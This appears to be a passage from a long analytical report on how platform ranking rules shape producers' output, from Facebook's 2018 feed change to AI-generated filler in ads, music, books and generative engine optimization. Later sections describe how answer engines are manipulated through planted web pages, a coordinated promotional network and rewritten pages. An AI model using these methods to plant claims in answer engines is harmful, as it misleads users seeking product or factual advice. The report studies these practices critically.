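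This doesn't refute the internal report, because Facebook never named the party that gave the estimate. Batorski also looked only at official pages, while much of the fighting happened elsewhere. MEMO 98, an election-monitoring group, examined 8,848 posts from the Polish campaign of autumn 2019 and found intolerant rhetoric but no disinformation or dangerous speech on official pages. MEMO 98 had no similar count from before 2018, so its study can't show whether the rhetoric had worsened.

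Political events may explain some of the hostility that people blamed on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish public pages about social and political debate. That rise covers the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. The clashes were an obvious cause of hostility, and the period began before the ranking change. In Poland, the migrant crisis of 2015 had already sharpened divisions.

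### Less of everything except politics

The largest study of what publishers and creators posted measured subject matter rather than tone. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) asked 1,115 American users which public pages and groups they followed. They collected 193 million posts from 2012 to 2023 from a random tenth of those pages and groups, and used a language model to label each post as political or not. They then compared what happened after each ranking change with a statistical forecast based on earlier trends.

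After the January 2018 change, the political share of posts was 15.5% higher than forecast in the first year and 22.1% higher by the fourth. These are relative increases, so a share of 18% would become about 21% in the first year. The number of political posts barely changed, so if both results are right, pages and groups must have published about 13% fewer posts in total than forecast in the first year and 18% fewer by the fourth.

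Zaman and colleagues describe this as Facebook filtering non-political posts out of people's feeds. But they counted what pages and groups published, which Facebook's ranking can't filter directly. More likely, the people running non-political pages posted less once fewer readers saw their work. Publishers did lose readers. Hagey and Horwitz report that Topix, a site known for local community forums, lost 53% of its traffic in the first half of 2018. More than a dozen publishing executives told them that the change finally convinced them they couldn't rely on Facebook.

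The forecast may also be wrong, because there was no comparison group of pages unaffected by the change. The same method gives a 4.2% rise in political posts from an earlier ranking change in June 2016, but the following year included a presidential election, which could also explain the rise. The labels don't record hostility either, so a party that moved from housing policy to insults would look the same before and after.

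### What Facebook changed, and how it replied

In April 2019, a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. The company's integrity team later focused on a part of the ranking formula that promoted a post if people were likely to share or comment on it further down the chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing its effect on civic and health information curbed false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

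The team wanted to extend the change to other subjects. According to an internal memo by Anna Stepanov, who presented the plan, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI was the company's measure of meaningful interactions, and its own researchers had already told it that the measure was rewarding outrage. The later damage is harder to call unintended because the company refused a remedy to protect that measure.

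Facebook eventually cut the weight of an angry reaction from 5 to 0. It also announced in August 2021 that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

*What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (Clegg, 2021) was Facebook's formal reply to the Journal's series. Nick Clegg, the company's vice-president of global affairs, denied that it ignored inconvenient research and argued that some proposed fixes would do more harm than good. The argument about fixes is reasonable in general, but he didn't discuss the 2018 ranking change or dispute what the parties had said. A spokesman, Andy Stone, had told the Journal that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. He was probably right, but a ranking change can make political posts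 nastier without being the main cause of polarization.

The change also did some good. According to another internal memo, posts from close connections were more trustworthy and people found them more meaningful. The decline in comments slowed too. But when Facebook repeatedly surveyed users in summer 2018, many said their feeds had got worse.

### Experiments on producers

Many studies of ranking changes measure only what people see or how they react, so their results don't show whether producers changed anything. Tubefilter's *YouTube’s Recommendation Algorithm Suggests Increasingly Longer Videos, Study Finds* (2018) describes a Pew Research Center study that followed chains of recommendations and found they led to longer videos. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* covers a study in which engagement with local Republican pages rose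 on Facebook in 2018 but not on Twitter. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) compares reactions to news with reactions to posts by companies such as Walmart and Netflix.

*Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to feedback on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Between June and October 2022, the researchers gave one or two anonymous upvotes to new questions from randomly chosen users and left others alone. The final sample had 22,856 users. Within four weeks, 28.8% of those given an upvote had asked another question, compared with 27.1% of the rest, and 18.4% had answered someone else's question, compared with 16.3%. A second upvote had no additional effect.

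An upvote also raises a question's ranking, so more people see it and someone is more likely to answer. Wachs and colleagues estimate that this explains little of the increase in asking but much of the increase in answering. People who get help seem to become more willing to give it. After 12 weeks, the effect on asking had faded but the effect on answering remained.

*Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (2022) reports an experiment in which Facebook showed posts by a random 2% of its content producers to more of their followers. Those producers received 26% more likes and 9% more comments than a similar group, but posted only 0.19% more. Srinivasan (2023), by contrast, found in data on Reddit and TikTok that people whose posts went viral more than doubled their output for a month.

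These results needn't conflict. Going viral brings far more attention than a 26% rise in likes, and a business that already posts to a schedule may have little reason to post more. Responses also varied widely from one user to another when Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026), in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, randomly showed some Twitter users' posts to more people.

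Extra attention can also affect what people make. Wachs and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment on Reddit in which people who received Gold, a visible award from another user, posted more, and their new posts became more like the one that had won the award. Of these results, this is the closest to what BuzzFeed and the Polish party described.

The tiny effect on Facebook's producers therefore doesn't mean that its 2018 rule had a tiny effect on content. The chosen producers got a larger audience whatever they posted, so they had no new reason to post an insult rather than explain a housing bill. To measure the rule's effect, Facebook would have had to score some producers' posts by the new formula and others' by the old one, and let the producers find out which kinds of post now reached more people.

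## What changed when filler became almost free to make?

In the earlier cases, producers had to spend money or time on every item. Demand Media paid a freelancer $15 for a page about burnt carpet, and the Reply Girls had to film themselves five times a day. This limited how much anyone could make purely to suit a scoring rule. Generative AI removed most of that limit. Companies released tools for writing, drawing, composing and coding to help people make things faster, or make things they couldn't before. Many people use them that way, but others use them to make filler, material that looks acceptable enough to fill a slot that earns traffic or money.

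### Making got cheaper faster than checking

*After One-Click Video* describes a team, run by one of the paper's two authors, that has made short videos for more than ten years. A five-minute science video with animated graphics used to take the team five days. In September 2026, people began asking a language model to write a program that draws the whole video. With this method, the team makes three to five videos a day, and a person checks each one. If the team skips the quality checks and the videos only have to look good, it can make about twenty a day, at least four times as many. These figures come from a single team, but they show how checking can become the most time-consuming part of honest work.

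Web pages have become cheaper to make too. In March 2026 DoubleVerify, a company that checks where advertisements appear, described a network of more than 200 sites that it called AutoBait. The operators had left their instructions to a language model visible in the sites' code. According to Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026), they asked the model for slideshows that opened with "the most sensational or shocking points" and for photographs that seemed to come from an ordinary person's phone. Each article page cost less than $2.25 to generate.

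The $20 content-farm page in the earlier example needed 2,000 visits to break even. At the same advertising rates, a $2.25 page needs 225. At one visitor a day, the $20 page would take five and a half years to pay for itself and the $2.25 page about seven months. Producers can therefore profit from thousands of subjects that were too obscure for Demand Media.

An editor still needs about as long to read a machine-written story as any other. It may even take longer to reject, because editors could once spot many weak submissions by the bad spelling and clumsy sentences in the first paragraph. Software can do some of the checking. A detector can quickly estimate whether a machine wrote something, and in the experiment by Yu and colleagues a language model kept almost all pages with deliberate errors out of the top results. But judging whether a novel is worth reading is much harder to automate.

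### How a good filter can let in mostly bad items

Suppose a magazine employs someone to screen submissions, and that person passes 90% of the good stories and 5% of the bad ones to the editor. The magazine gets 1,000 stories a month, and half are good. The editor receives 450 good stories and 25 bad ones, so about 95% of them are good.

Then bad submissions rise to 9,500, while good writers still send 500. Good stories fall from half of submissions to one in twenty, and the magazine's reader has ten times as much to read. The reader is as skilled as ever, but now passes 450 good stories and 475 bad ones, so less than half of what reaches the editor is good.

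| Situation | Good stories passed | Bad stories passed | Good share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 good and 500 bad submissions | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 500 good and 9,500 bad | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| The same, but fluent filler fools the reader 20% of the time | 450 | 1,900 | 19% |
| 500 good and 9,500 bad, with two independent readers | 405 | 24 | 94% |

Adding a second reader, who only has to read the 925 stories that the first one passed, almost restores the old share. But the magazine now turns away 95 good stories a month instead of 50. These figures also depend on the two readers making unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, since fluent prose that fools one will often fool the other.

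In the toy model from *After One-Click Video*, a video platform's filter gets worse as more uploads arrive. The platform tries each new video on 100 people, then shows the successful ones to 500 and the most successful of those to 2,500. Viewers' time for these trials is fixed, so if uploads increase tenfold, only ten people can try each new video. If about half of viewers finish a typical video, a test on 100 people will usually measure that rate to within about 5 percentage points, but a test on ten will often miss by 16. The platform could keep testing on 100 people, but if viewers originally spent 10% of their time on untested videos, they would now spend all of it on them.

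Good videos start at 5% of uploads in the model. What happens next depends on the videos that producers add:

- If the added videos are ordinary mediocre ones, the top pool is still almost all good when uploads triple. The good share falls to about 12% when uploads reach ten times the original volume, and to 0.1% at a hundred times.
- If good videos multiply as fast as bad ones, they still make up only about 10% of the top pool at a hundred times the volume, because the trials have become so small.
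- If producers design all the added videos to just pass the trial, a tripling is enough to bring the good share down to the 7% mentioned earlier.

Tripling the volume is therefore harmless in the model unless producers target the measure. Good videos fell below half of the top pool at somewhere between about three and forty times the original volume when the paper's illustrative numbers were halved or doubled one at a time.

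The model also assumes that viewers' reactions are the platform's only evidence of quality. Real platforms know who uploaded a video and can favour accounts with a good record. The paper predicts that they will, which would keep feeds watchable but make it harder for newcomers to find an audience.

### Websites funded by advertising

DoubleVerify reports that there were more than five times as many sites with low-quality AI content in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, and that traffic to them quadrupled. Its count of monthly ad requests from such pages rose from 184 million in January to 834 million in September, according to Flynn and Fischer (2026) in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization*. They link the growth partly to publishers and brands competing to influence what chatbots recommend, which the next section covers.

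DoubleVerify sells advertisers protection from these sites, so it benefits if they seem alarming. Its count would also rise if its detection improved. And a page can request an ad without anyone buying the space.

In a study with the Association of National Advertisers and the technology firm Fiducia, the advertising-industry body TAG estimated that AI slop received between 1.3% and 2.4% of what advertisers spent through automated auctions on the open web in the first quarter of 2026. The higher figure came from classifying whole sites and the lower one from classifying individual pages, with people checking the pages that software flagged (PPC Land, 2026). The study counted only low-value, mass-produced material as slop and excluded machine-written text that an editor had improved.

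In the study, advertisers paid $7.08 for a thousand good-quality ad displays on slop pages, 15% more than the $6.15 they paid on clean ones. This is because they judge a page by whether people can see the ad and whether the visitors are human, measures they adopted to avoid paying for hidden ads and automated traffic. Slop did slightly better on visibility, at 77.2% against 74.9%, and had less suspicious traffic, at 0.05% against 0.32%. Its makers build pages that load quickly and display ads prominently, and neither measure depends on whether the article is any good.

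Advertisers can protect themselves by buying only from publishers they know, where the study found almost no slop. But only about one in 27 ad displays on unknown sites was on a slop page, so an advertiser that avoided all those sites would mostly take money away from legitimate pages, and small honest publishers would lose income.

DoubleVerify and its competitor Integral Ad Science sell more selective filters. Integral Ad Science's version worked only on English text when the company released it in May 2026. The rise in ad requests up to September suggests that such filters haven't discouraged people from building the sites, though they may have reduced how many ads those sites sell.

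### Social platforms that reward reach

When a platform pays creators from a fixed pool, each additional video slightly reduces what the others earn. TikTok set up a $200 million fund for American creators in 2020 and divided it by views. According to *After One-Click Video*, one well-known creator's pay fell from about 5 cents to 2.5 cents per thousand views as more people joined, and TikTok closed the fund in December 2023. Much of this happened before generative AI was widespread, but AI filler would reduce payments from a fixed pool in the same way.

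Lowering pay per view to discourage filler may discourage good work first. Suppose a careful video costs $100 to make and gets 3 million views, while a filler video costs $1 and gets 100,000. At 5 cents per thousand views, the careful video earns $150 and the filler earns $5, so both are profitable. At 2.5 cents, the careful video loses $25 and the filler still makes a profit of $1.50. To drive out only the filler, the platform would have to pay the two at different rates, which requires being able to tell them apart.

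LinkedIn rewards most members with attention instead of money. It offered an "enhance your post" feature that used AI to edit their drafts. In July 2026, the detection company Pangram classified more than 40% of LinkedIn's long posts as entirely AI-generated and called it the most AI-saturated platform, according to *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Rogelberg, 2026). Like DoubleVerify, Pangram benefits commercially if such figures worry people.

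That summer LinkedIn decided to replace the feature with a proofreader. It also let members report posts with a button labelled "seems like AI slop". They used it more than a million times in about two weeks. LinkedIn said views of posts it classified as slop had fallen by 40% from a few weeks earlier.

This is encouraging, but LinkedIn improved its automatic detection at the same time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the button contributed. Engadget's *LinkedIn says its AI slop button is working* notes that LinkedIn was also vague about how it used the reports. Views of posts classified as slop would also fall if producers learned to write slop that LinkedIn didn't recognise. TechRadar's *Over a million people have clicked LinkedIn's "seems like AI slop" button* describes its writer's own feed as still full of slop.

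Members whose posts attract enough reports may now see a message saying so in their statistics. This could persuade some of them to put more thought into what they write, but changing the wording is easier. LinkedIn's product chief, Hari Srinivasan, said he was himself increasingly conscious of how not to sound like AI. Honest members also risk unfair reports, for instance if they used AI to correct their English or if someone dislikes them. LinkedIn says it has safeguards and that no single report decides how widely a post spreads, but it hasn't published an error rate.

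When Digg, a link-sharing site, launched a test version, people trying to improve their search rankings noticed that Google still gave weight to links from the site. Automated accounts arrived within hours, and Digg couldn't control them. In March 2026 it laid off staff and shut its app, which removed the bots but also took the app away from honest users. Digg couldn't have removed the incentive because it came from Google's ranking.

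### Music streaming

Deezer, a French streaming service, has published the most detailed figures on AI music. It received 30,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in September 2025, 60,000 in January 2026 and nearly 75,000 in April, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) puts the June figure at about 90,000 a day, more than half of all new uploads on the busiest days.

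The company says AI tracks made up 39% of uploads in January and 44% in April, which leaves roughly 94,000 other uploads a day in January and 95,000 in April. In June there were probably still around 90,000. At least on these figures, AI music has added to human music without replacing it.

Deezer's listeners hear little AI music. AI tracks account for between 1 and 3% of its streams, and Deezer found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. Fraudsters use automated accounts to play their own tracks and collect royalties. Having many tracks helps them avoid detection, because a million fake plays look suspicious on one song but not when spread over 10,000.

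Deezer labels AI tracks, excludes fraudulent streams from royalties, and leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. The small audience is therefore partly a result of Deezer's policies, and doesn't show how much AI music people would listen to if the service recommended it. In a survey that Deezer commissioned, 97% of people couldn't tell AI songs from a human one in a blind test. Listener reports would therefore be a poor way to detect AI music, though they could still identify songs that people find bad.

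Deezer says its detector wrongly flags fewer than one human-made track in 10,000. With about 90,000 human tracks a day, that is at most nine a day, or roughly 3,300 a year. Those musicians would lose their place in recommendations, but the harm seems small next to the millions of AI tracks the tool catches. Deezer licenses the detector to other companies, so it has an interest in reporting a low error rate.

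These measures have protected listeners and royalties better than they have deterred uploads, which tripled in nine months while the measures were in force. Distributors usually send a track to many streaming services at once, so a producer whom Deezer refuses to pay can still earn money elsewhere. In July 2026 Deezer announced that it would also delete AI tracks that people had used for fraud or that nobody had played for six months.

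In 2024, Spotify stopped paying for tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams. This makes it harder to profit from fake plays by spreading them across many songs. A million plays over 10,000 songs is 100 each, which now earns nothing. But the rule also stops payment to the people who made little-played tracks, most of whom had done nothing wrong. According to The Quietus' *Spotify Removes 75 Million 'Spam' Tracks Amid AI Crackdown*, musicians and their unions objected that 86% of everything on Spotify would fall below the threshold.

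The threshold didn't end spam. *Spotify removes 75 million tracks in crackdown on AI misuse* (The Express Tribune, September 2025) reported that Spotify had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in the previous year. A filter caught some of them before publication. Not all were AI-generated, and Spotify says it lets musicians decide whether to use AI.

An upload fee, like the entry fee Zhu and colleagues proposed, would affect small musicians in a similar way. Suppose the average filler track earns 20 cents. A fee of $1 would make it unprofitable, and a band releasing 12 songs would pay only $12. But someone recording songs for a few friends would pay the fee and get nothing back, while a fraudster whose tracks earned $2 each would keep uploading.

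Tidal, a smaller service, decided to withhold royalties on wholly AI-generated music starting 15 July 2026. It told 404 Media that "wholly" meant that every component of a track came from generative AI. This definition protects musicians who use AI for part of a song, but it also gives fraudsters the obvious workaround of adding one component that AI didn't generate.

### Has AI added books that readers value?

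People can self-publish e-books on Amazon at almost no cost. Monthly releases rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. Much of the increase involved AI. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found AI text in more than half of 2025 releases. These books had fewer readers and lower star ratings than books without AI text.

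Readers can end up with more good books even when the average book gets worse. Suppose people publish 1,000 novels a month and you would enjoy 2% of them, or 20. AI then adds 2,000 more a month, and you would enjoy 0.5% of those, or 10. The share you would enjoy has halved to 1%, but the number has risen from 20 to 30.

In the January 2026 version of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel ranked each month's book releases within a category by how many people had rated them. The top 100 were no more popular than before AI, but the next thousand were more popular. In the revised version, they estimate that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value readers get from books beyond what they pay, by 7% in 2025. The number and quality of human-written books stayed stable, according to a passage quoted in Conversable Economist (2026). The gap in readership between AI and human books narrowed from 2023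 to 2025. Most of the quality gap arose because authors whose earlier books had done badly were more likely to use AI.

The 7% estimate warrants some caution. In the paper's type of demand model, each available book adds some value to the selection, so extra books can't make readers worse off, and the data determine only the size of the benefit. The model leaves out the time people spend searching among bad books, which is one of the main ways filler could harm them.

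AI-generated books also compete with other writers' work. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels released from January 2023 to March 2026 and matched them to daily sales. Books in which more than a quarter of the text came from AI made up 20% of titles and 12.1% of sales. Their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. The best-selling one earned $643,000 before Amazon's commission. These books shouldn't all be called filler, but none disclosed whether they contained AI text, so buyers may not have known what they were getting.

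Over the same period, the number of books with any sales in a quarter grew 19.2-fold, while revenue grew only 8.9-fold. The resulting 54% fall in revenue per selling book overstates the problem because the sample contains no books from before 2023. It starts with only new releases and gradually fills with older books, which usually sell less. Counting only each book's sales up to 90 days after release gives a better comparison. By that measure, the average revenue of books without AI text fell in seven of eight genres between 2023 and 2025.

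The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror, where AI had spread least and revenue for books without AI text rose by 35%. This pattern suggests that AI books took sales from human ones, but doesn't prove it, because readers may have been moving to these genres anyway.

Reimers and Waldfogel found that AI hadn't displaced authors who were publishing before language models arrived. Both studies may be right, because authors can keep writing for some time after their income falls. The studies also cover different books. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked only at genre fiction, where AI may be especially useful because readers like familiar plots.

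In September 2023, Amazon limited each account to three new books a day. This barely affects honest authors, since hardly anyone writes that fast, but it allows 1,095 books a year. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention a romance author who reportedly released more than 200 novels in a year under 21 pen names, which is well within the limit for a single account. The cap may have stopped the most extreme uploaders, but total releases later doubled. A limit low enough to stop that author, such as one book a month, would also restrict small publishers reissuing old titles.

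### Closing the door

Magazines have less capacity to check submissions than Amazon or Deezer. The science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld, which pays for stories, blocked more than 500 machine-written submissions in the first twenty days of February 2023. Its editors couldn't keep up, so they closed submissions. That kept out all the filler, but also honest writers. It probably hurts unknown writers most, because editors can still ask established writers for stories.

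Stack Overflow banned AI-written answers in December 2022, partly because they were overwhelming its moderators. Moderators still have to examine any answer they suspect was written by AI, so a ban saves them time only if most people obey it.

Open-source projects, whose code anyone may inspect and change, depend heavily on volunteers to check bug reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, wrote in July 2025 that only about 5% of the security reports curl had received that year described real vulnerabilities, and that about 20% were AI slop. Three or four people spent at least half an hour each on every report, so a false report that a model might write in a minute can use up two hours of other people's time. Proposed code changes create a similar burden, because someone has to understand them before accepting them.

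In January 2026 Stenberg announced that curl would stop paying rewards for security reports, to remove the incentive to send bad ones. The change also ended payment for researchers who found real flaws. It can't deter people who want the credit for finding a flaw, or who sincerely believe that a flaw described in a model's output is real.

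## What do AI answer engines reward, and what happens to the sites they draw on?

An answer engine answers a question by writing new text based on web pages it retrieves. Examples include ChatGPT with search and the AI Overviews that Google puts above its ordinary results. In February 2026, 60% of American adults said they read AI summaries in search results, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026). The aim is benign. Someone who wants to know how long to rest pancake batter gets an answer without scrolling through the personal story that comes before the recipe.

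A search engine sends visitors to a producer's site, but an answer engine may only cite the site or mention the producer's product. Changing pages to get these citations and mentions is called generative engine optimization (GEO).

### From question to citation

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, collected 90 days of answers to 651 questions about American home internet. They then sent the questions again through the interfaces that OpenAI and Google offer to programmers, which reveal some of the searches behind each answer. The models were small ones (GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite), so larger ones may behave differently. An answer takes five steps, and producers have some influence at each:

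1. **The engine rewrites the question.** ChatGPT turned each question into about four search queries and kept 43% of its words. Producers can't see these queries, but famous ones have an advantage. If the model would have recommended a brand from memory, it put that brand into its queries 67% of the time, compared with 11% otherwise.
2. **It retrieves pages.** ChatGPT consulted 26 per question on average. A producer can write about what people ask, and can let the engine's crawler in or keep it out.
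3. **It picks passages.** A producer can write a paragraph that makes sense by itself. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, examined the data that ChatGPT's website sends to the browser. About 17% of the snippets from cited pages had at least 500 characters, compared with under 2% of those from uncited pages.
4. **It writes the answer.** The model mixes what it has retrieved with what it remembers. When ChatGPT named a brand that the user hadn't, 46% of the time no cited page mentioned that brand. A producer can influence this only slowly, by becoming better known.
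5. **It cites some of the pages.** ChatGPT cited about three of the 26. It cited 44% of the pages its own search ranked first and 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th.

The second step matters most. Among pages on the same website, differences in how ChatGPT's search retrieved them explained 32% of the variation in citations, while all the measured features of the pages together explained 2.8%. Ranking high on Google helps little, since 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were not in Google's top 50 results for the same queries.

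Consultants often advise site owners to add a block of frequently asked questions, but when Chen and Koudas compared pages within the same site, those with the block had no citation advantage. Across all sites, pages with the block got 18% more citations only because better-known sites use it more. Suppose every page on a famous site gets ten citations and every page on an obscure site gets two, whatever the page contains. Each site has 100 pages, and the block is on 43 of the famous site's and 23 of the obscure site's, which are the real shares for the most-cited and least-cited quarters of websites. Pages with the block then average 7.2 citations, a third more than the 5.4 for the rest, even though the block has no effect. Summary boxes, author boxes and faster pages also lost their advantage when pages were compared within the same site.

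Site owners who add these blocks are like those who padded pages to a word count that Google never asked for. The engine's inconsistency helps such beliefs survive, because a site owner who adds a block and then happens to be cited more often that week will probably credit the block. When Chen and Koudas asked ChatGPT the same question twice in a day, the cited pages overlapped by only 15%. Jiang and colleagues ran each of 80 questions 20 times, and over 40% of the pages ChatGPT considered for a typical question turned up in just one run.

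Among pages on the same site, the only property that still predicted citations was having a title or paragraph close to the questions people ask. A page that was one standard deviation closer on either measure got about 15% more citations. This can reward clear writing, but it can also reward making a separate page for every way of phrasing a question.

### Does rewriting a page help once everyone does it?

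Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term generative engine optimization (GEO) in a paper presented in 2024. They had a language model rewrite web pages, for example by adding statistics, quotations or references, and measured how much of an AI answer engine's response drew on each page. They reported gains in visibility of up to 40%. They changed only one page at a time, and the engine had already retrieved that page.

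*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested the same kinds of rewriting on over 1,900 queries about products, news, debates and general questions. It measured how much earlier the engine cited a page after it was rewritten. With GPT-4o mini, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject produced a statistically significant gain, and with Claude 3.5 Haiku none did. The most successful method, which put a summary written for the model above a product description, moved retail products up 0.36 places on average, while moving the unaltered description to the top of the model's input raised it 2.77 places. Adding statistics to pages about debates moved them down 0.8 places.

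The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. An engine can spend more words on a page without citing it any earlier.

Puerto and colleagues also varied how many of ten competing producers used a rewriting method. The first to adopt it gained most, and the average gain fell towards zero as others joined in, because ten products can't all move up a list of ten. This resembles the contest between the two cooks, except that nobody has to end up worse off if the rewriting takes little effort. Readers can gain if it improves the pages.

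*What Gets Cited* (Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar, 2026) tested which sources AI models prefer to cite. In each of 252,000 trials, one of six models saw two product reviews that differed in a single respect, and the researchers recorded which review it cited first. They invented the brands so that the models couldn't rely on reputation, and they swapped the order of the reviews.

All six models strongly favoured reviews that were on topic, gave a price and carried a recent date. A price is useful to a shopper, so favouring it rewards better content. A date is useful only if it's true, and a producer can change it without checking any facts. Most models also preferred confident reviews to hedged ones, and GPT-5.2 chose the confident version about 83% of the time. This gives reviewers a reason not to admit when they're unsure how well a vacuum cleaner works. The models also preferred claims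 backed by evidence, which counteracts that incentive.

The researchers work for Sprinklr, a company that sells marketing software, and they turned the results into a checklist for people who practise GEO. The tests also begin after retrieval, which has already excluded most pages. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) found that even among relevant pages that were retrieved, 43% received no citation before any changes were made.

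### Firms that rank themselves first

Many people ask answer engines which product to buy, and a ranked list is the easiest page to turn into an answer. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) found that "best-X" lists received 35.7% of the citations that went to articles, guides, videos and similar pages. Only 2.9% of all citations went to the website of the brand in question, while 75.2% went to other companies in the same business. A software firm can therefore gain by publishing a list of the ten best products in its field with its own at the top. The engine may then repeat the ranking without mentioning who wrote it.

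We can't tell from the study's figures how many of the lists were self-serving. Engines also differ in how they treat lists. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT often consulted lists and comparisons but was less likely to cite them than other pages at the same rank.

The best evidence that people are producing content to suit answer engines comes from China, where firms sell generative engine optimisation (GEO) as a service. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid a GEO vendor to publish two articles about a company that didn't exist. They then used the accounts that posted the articles to find others promoting the same clients in a coordinated way. They analysed 1,985 accounts on three platforms, which they estimate had published about 466,000 promotional articles. Most of the clients sold ordinary goods and services, but 17% of the articles for lesser-known clients promoted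 health products and 14% promoted financial services.

On the video site Bilibili, ranked lists grew from 16% of the main accounts' promotional articles in 2024 to 57% in 2025. These accounts presented themselves as news outlets or experts but had a median of nine followers, which suggests that the articles were written for machines.

Tang and colleagues then put ten buyers' questions to nine Chinese and American answer engines. At least 4.5% of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve came from the network's accounts. Counting every page that names the client raises the share to 20%, though some of those pages must be genuine coverage. When asked to rank road bikes, Baidu's assistant Wenxin twice described a market with "one king and four queens". The "king" was a client of the network, and more than half of the references for those answers had the client's brand or that phrase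 in their titles.

These shares don't apply to answers in general, because the researchers chose questions that the network was targeting. They also don't show how much the articles affected the answers. In a larger set of answers, the engines named the clients 52% of the time and the leading brands in the same categories 68% of the time, but some clients might have been named even without the articles.

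### Planted claims

Journalists have tested the effect more directly. In February 2026 Thomas Germain of the BBC posted an article on his own website ranking himself the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, based on a championship that doesn't exist. The article took 20 minutes to write, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Futurism reports that within 24 hours Google's Gemini, its AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it. The following month, China's national consumer-rights broadcast showed a GEO service getting major assistants to recommend a fictitious product as the best in its category.

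Germain's test was easy because no honest page about hot-dog eating among technology journalists existed to contradict his. An engine that finds only one source on a subject may treat it as reliable. Changing an answer about a well-documented subject would be harder, but many commercial questions also have few sources. Chen and Koudas repeated their study with small software vendors about which ChatGPT's model had little information. A cited third-party page that named a vendor multiplied the odds of the answer naming that vendor by about 40, compared with about four for the internet providers.

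Google has responded mainly by extending its existing rules. On 15 May 2026 it clarified that its spam policies cover AI answers in search, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). Its definition of spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". In its guide for website owners, Google adds that mass-producing pages to influence those responses violates its scaled content policy and is ineffective in the long run.

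Google has also explained why it has released so many spam updates in 2026, according to an attendee's account reported in *Google Search Spam Updates Use AI To Find AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026). At an event for website owners, it said that there was far more new content than before and that it was using AI to catch more of the spam.

The self-promoting list is hard to police under any of these rules, because a firm may honestly believe its product is the best and its list may be accurate about the other nine. An engine could do more by telling readers that the firm behind a ranking sells the product in first place, which would leave the list online but remove much of the benefit of writing it. For the coordinated network, Tang and colleagues argue that platforms also need to examine how accounts behave together, because each article looks ordinary on its own.

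### How many cited sources are machine-written?

For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through their ordinary websites, 280 about the environment and the rest about health or politics. The engines cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them, and the detector Pangram classified about 16% of those as AI-generated.

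| Engine | Average sources per answer | Share of cited sources classified as AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 8.4 | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 7.3 | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 7.9 | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 14.7 | 7.3% |

ChatGPT's percentage is based on all the pages it cited, including ones the detector didn't check, so its true share may be as high as Perplexity's. Copilot's lead is too large for this to matter. By topic, AI-generated pages made up 16.3% of the sources on health, 13.3% on the environment and 11.1% on politics. These shares also count pages the researchers couldn't read, so they are probably too low.

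The detector's errors also make the 16% more likely to be too low than too high. It missed about 31% of articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI slop, but made no mistakes on 200 texts written by people.

AI-generated pages aren't necessarily bad, and the researchers didn't check whether the ones in the audit were correct. Some were on a US government archive of medical papers, while 28 were on a fact-checking site that describes itself as AI-powered and says "Accuracy is hard". Of the AI-generated pages, 97% came from outside the 25 most-cited websites. Most websites in the audit appeared only once, so an engine that draws on varied sources has to rely on many sites whose record is hard to assess.

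### Do retrieval systems prefer machine-written text?

The audit can't show whether the engines favoured AI-generated pages or just found a lot of them. Laboratory studies can test for such a preference by giving a search system two versions of the same passage, one written by a person and one by a model. Several studies found that systems that compare the meaning of a question with the meaning of a page, as many modern ones do, tend to rank the model's version higher. This effect is called source bias. One proposed explanation is that machine-written text is more predictable, word by word, and the systems favour predictable text.

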